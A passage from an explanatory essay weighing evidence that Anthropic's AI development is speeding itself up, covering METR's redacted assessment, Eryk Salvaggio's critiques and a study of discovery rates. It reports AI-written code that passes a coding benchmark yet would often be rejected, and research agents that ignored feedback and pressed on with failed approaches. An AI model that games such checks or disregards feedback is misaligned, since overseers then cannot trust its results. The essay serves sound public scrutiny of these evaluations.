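The writer Eryk Salvaggio is unconvinced. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he points out that Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence shortly before selling shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also calls the assessment "commissioned by Anthropic", which is misleading because METR took no money and kept control of its conclusions.

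His worry about incentives is still reasonable. A company raising money may want investors to hear that its research is speeding up. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that METR could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. But METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had given the public, and METR said openly how much it had been unable to show.

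Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the conclusions harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That may well be true, but without those details readers have to trust METR on the 80% figure. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the full report.

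Salvaggio's second criticism is that benchmark scores can rise without a matching rise in other abilities, because the benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and developers now train models on such tasks. METR's *Notes* page reports supporting evidence from March 2026, when METR found that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known coding benchmark. METR limits its main claim to well-specified tasks for the same reason.

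Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Any automatic loop needs a signal that shows which changes are improvements, and at present people design those signals. He doubts that a model can produce equally good ones for every part of its own development. He expects a loop without new information from outside to behave like a microphone next to its loudspeaker, with many copies of one model repeating the same ideas. He cites an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the people who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering well, but they ignored feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed.

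The feedback loop depends little on whether there is a "self". A company in which people choose the goals and AI does the rest can still accelerate, as long as each model helps the whole organisation build the next one faster. METR measured the organisation and did not claim that Claude improves itself alone. Salvaggio's argument is stronger against forecasts like Cotra's, which need the speed-up to keep growing long after human judgement has become the slowest part of the process.

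### Counting discoveries

A researcher could avoid both Anthropic's redactions and its benchmarks by looking at what AI helps people discover. The *Notes* page describes how, in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery.

Anyone can check such records, and a new result can't be in a model's training data. But the records depend on many things besides AI's ability. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of one programme. That is enough to make the cybersecurity figures jump, and the jump might be due as much to the scale of the search as to faster improvement. Discoveries may also lag behind capability by months while people learn to use a new model. Of the three fields,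 algorithms are the closest to the feedback loop, because developers can use a better algorithm directly to build the next system.

AI systems settled several long-open mathematical problems in November and December 2026, so capability has clearly not stalled. These results are weaker evidence for a self-sustaining loop in which AI speeds up its own development, since a model can prove a famous theorem without helping to produce its successor any sooner.
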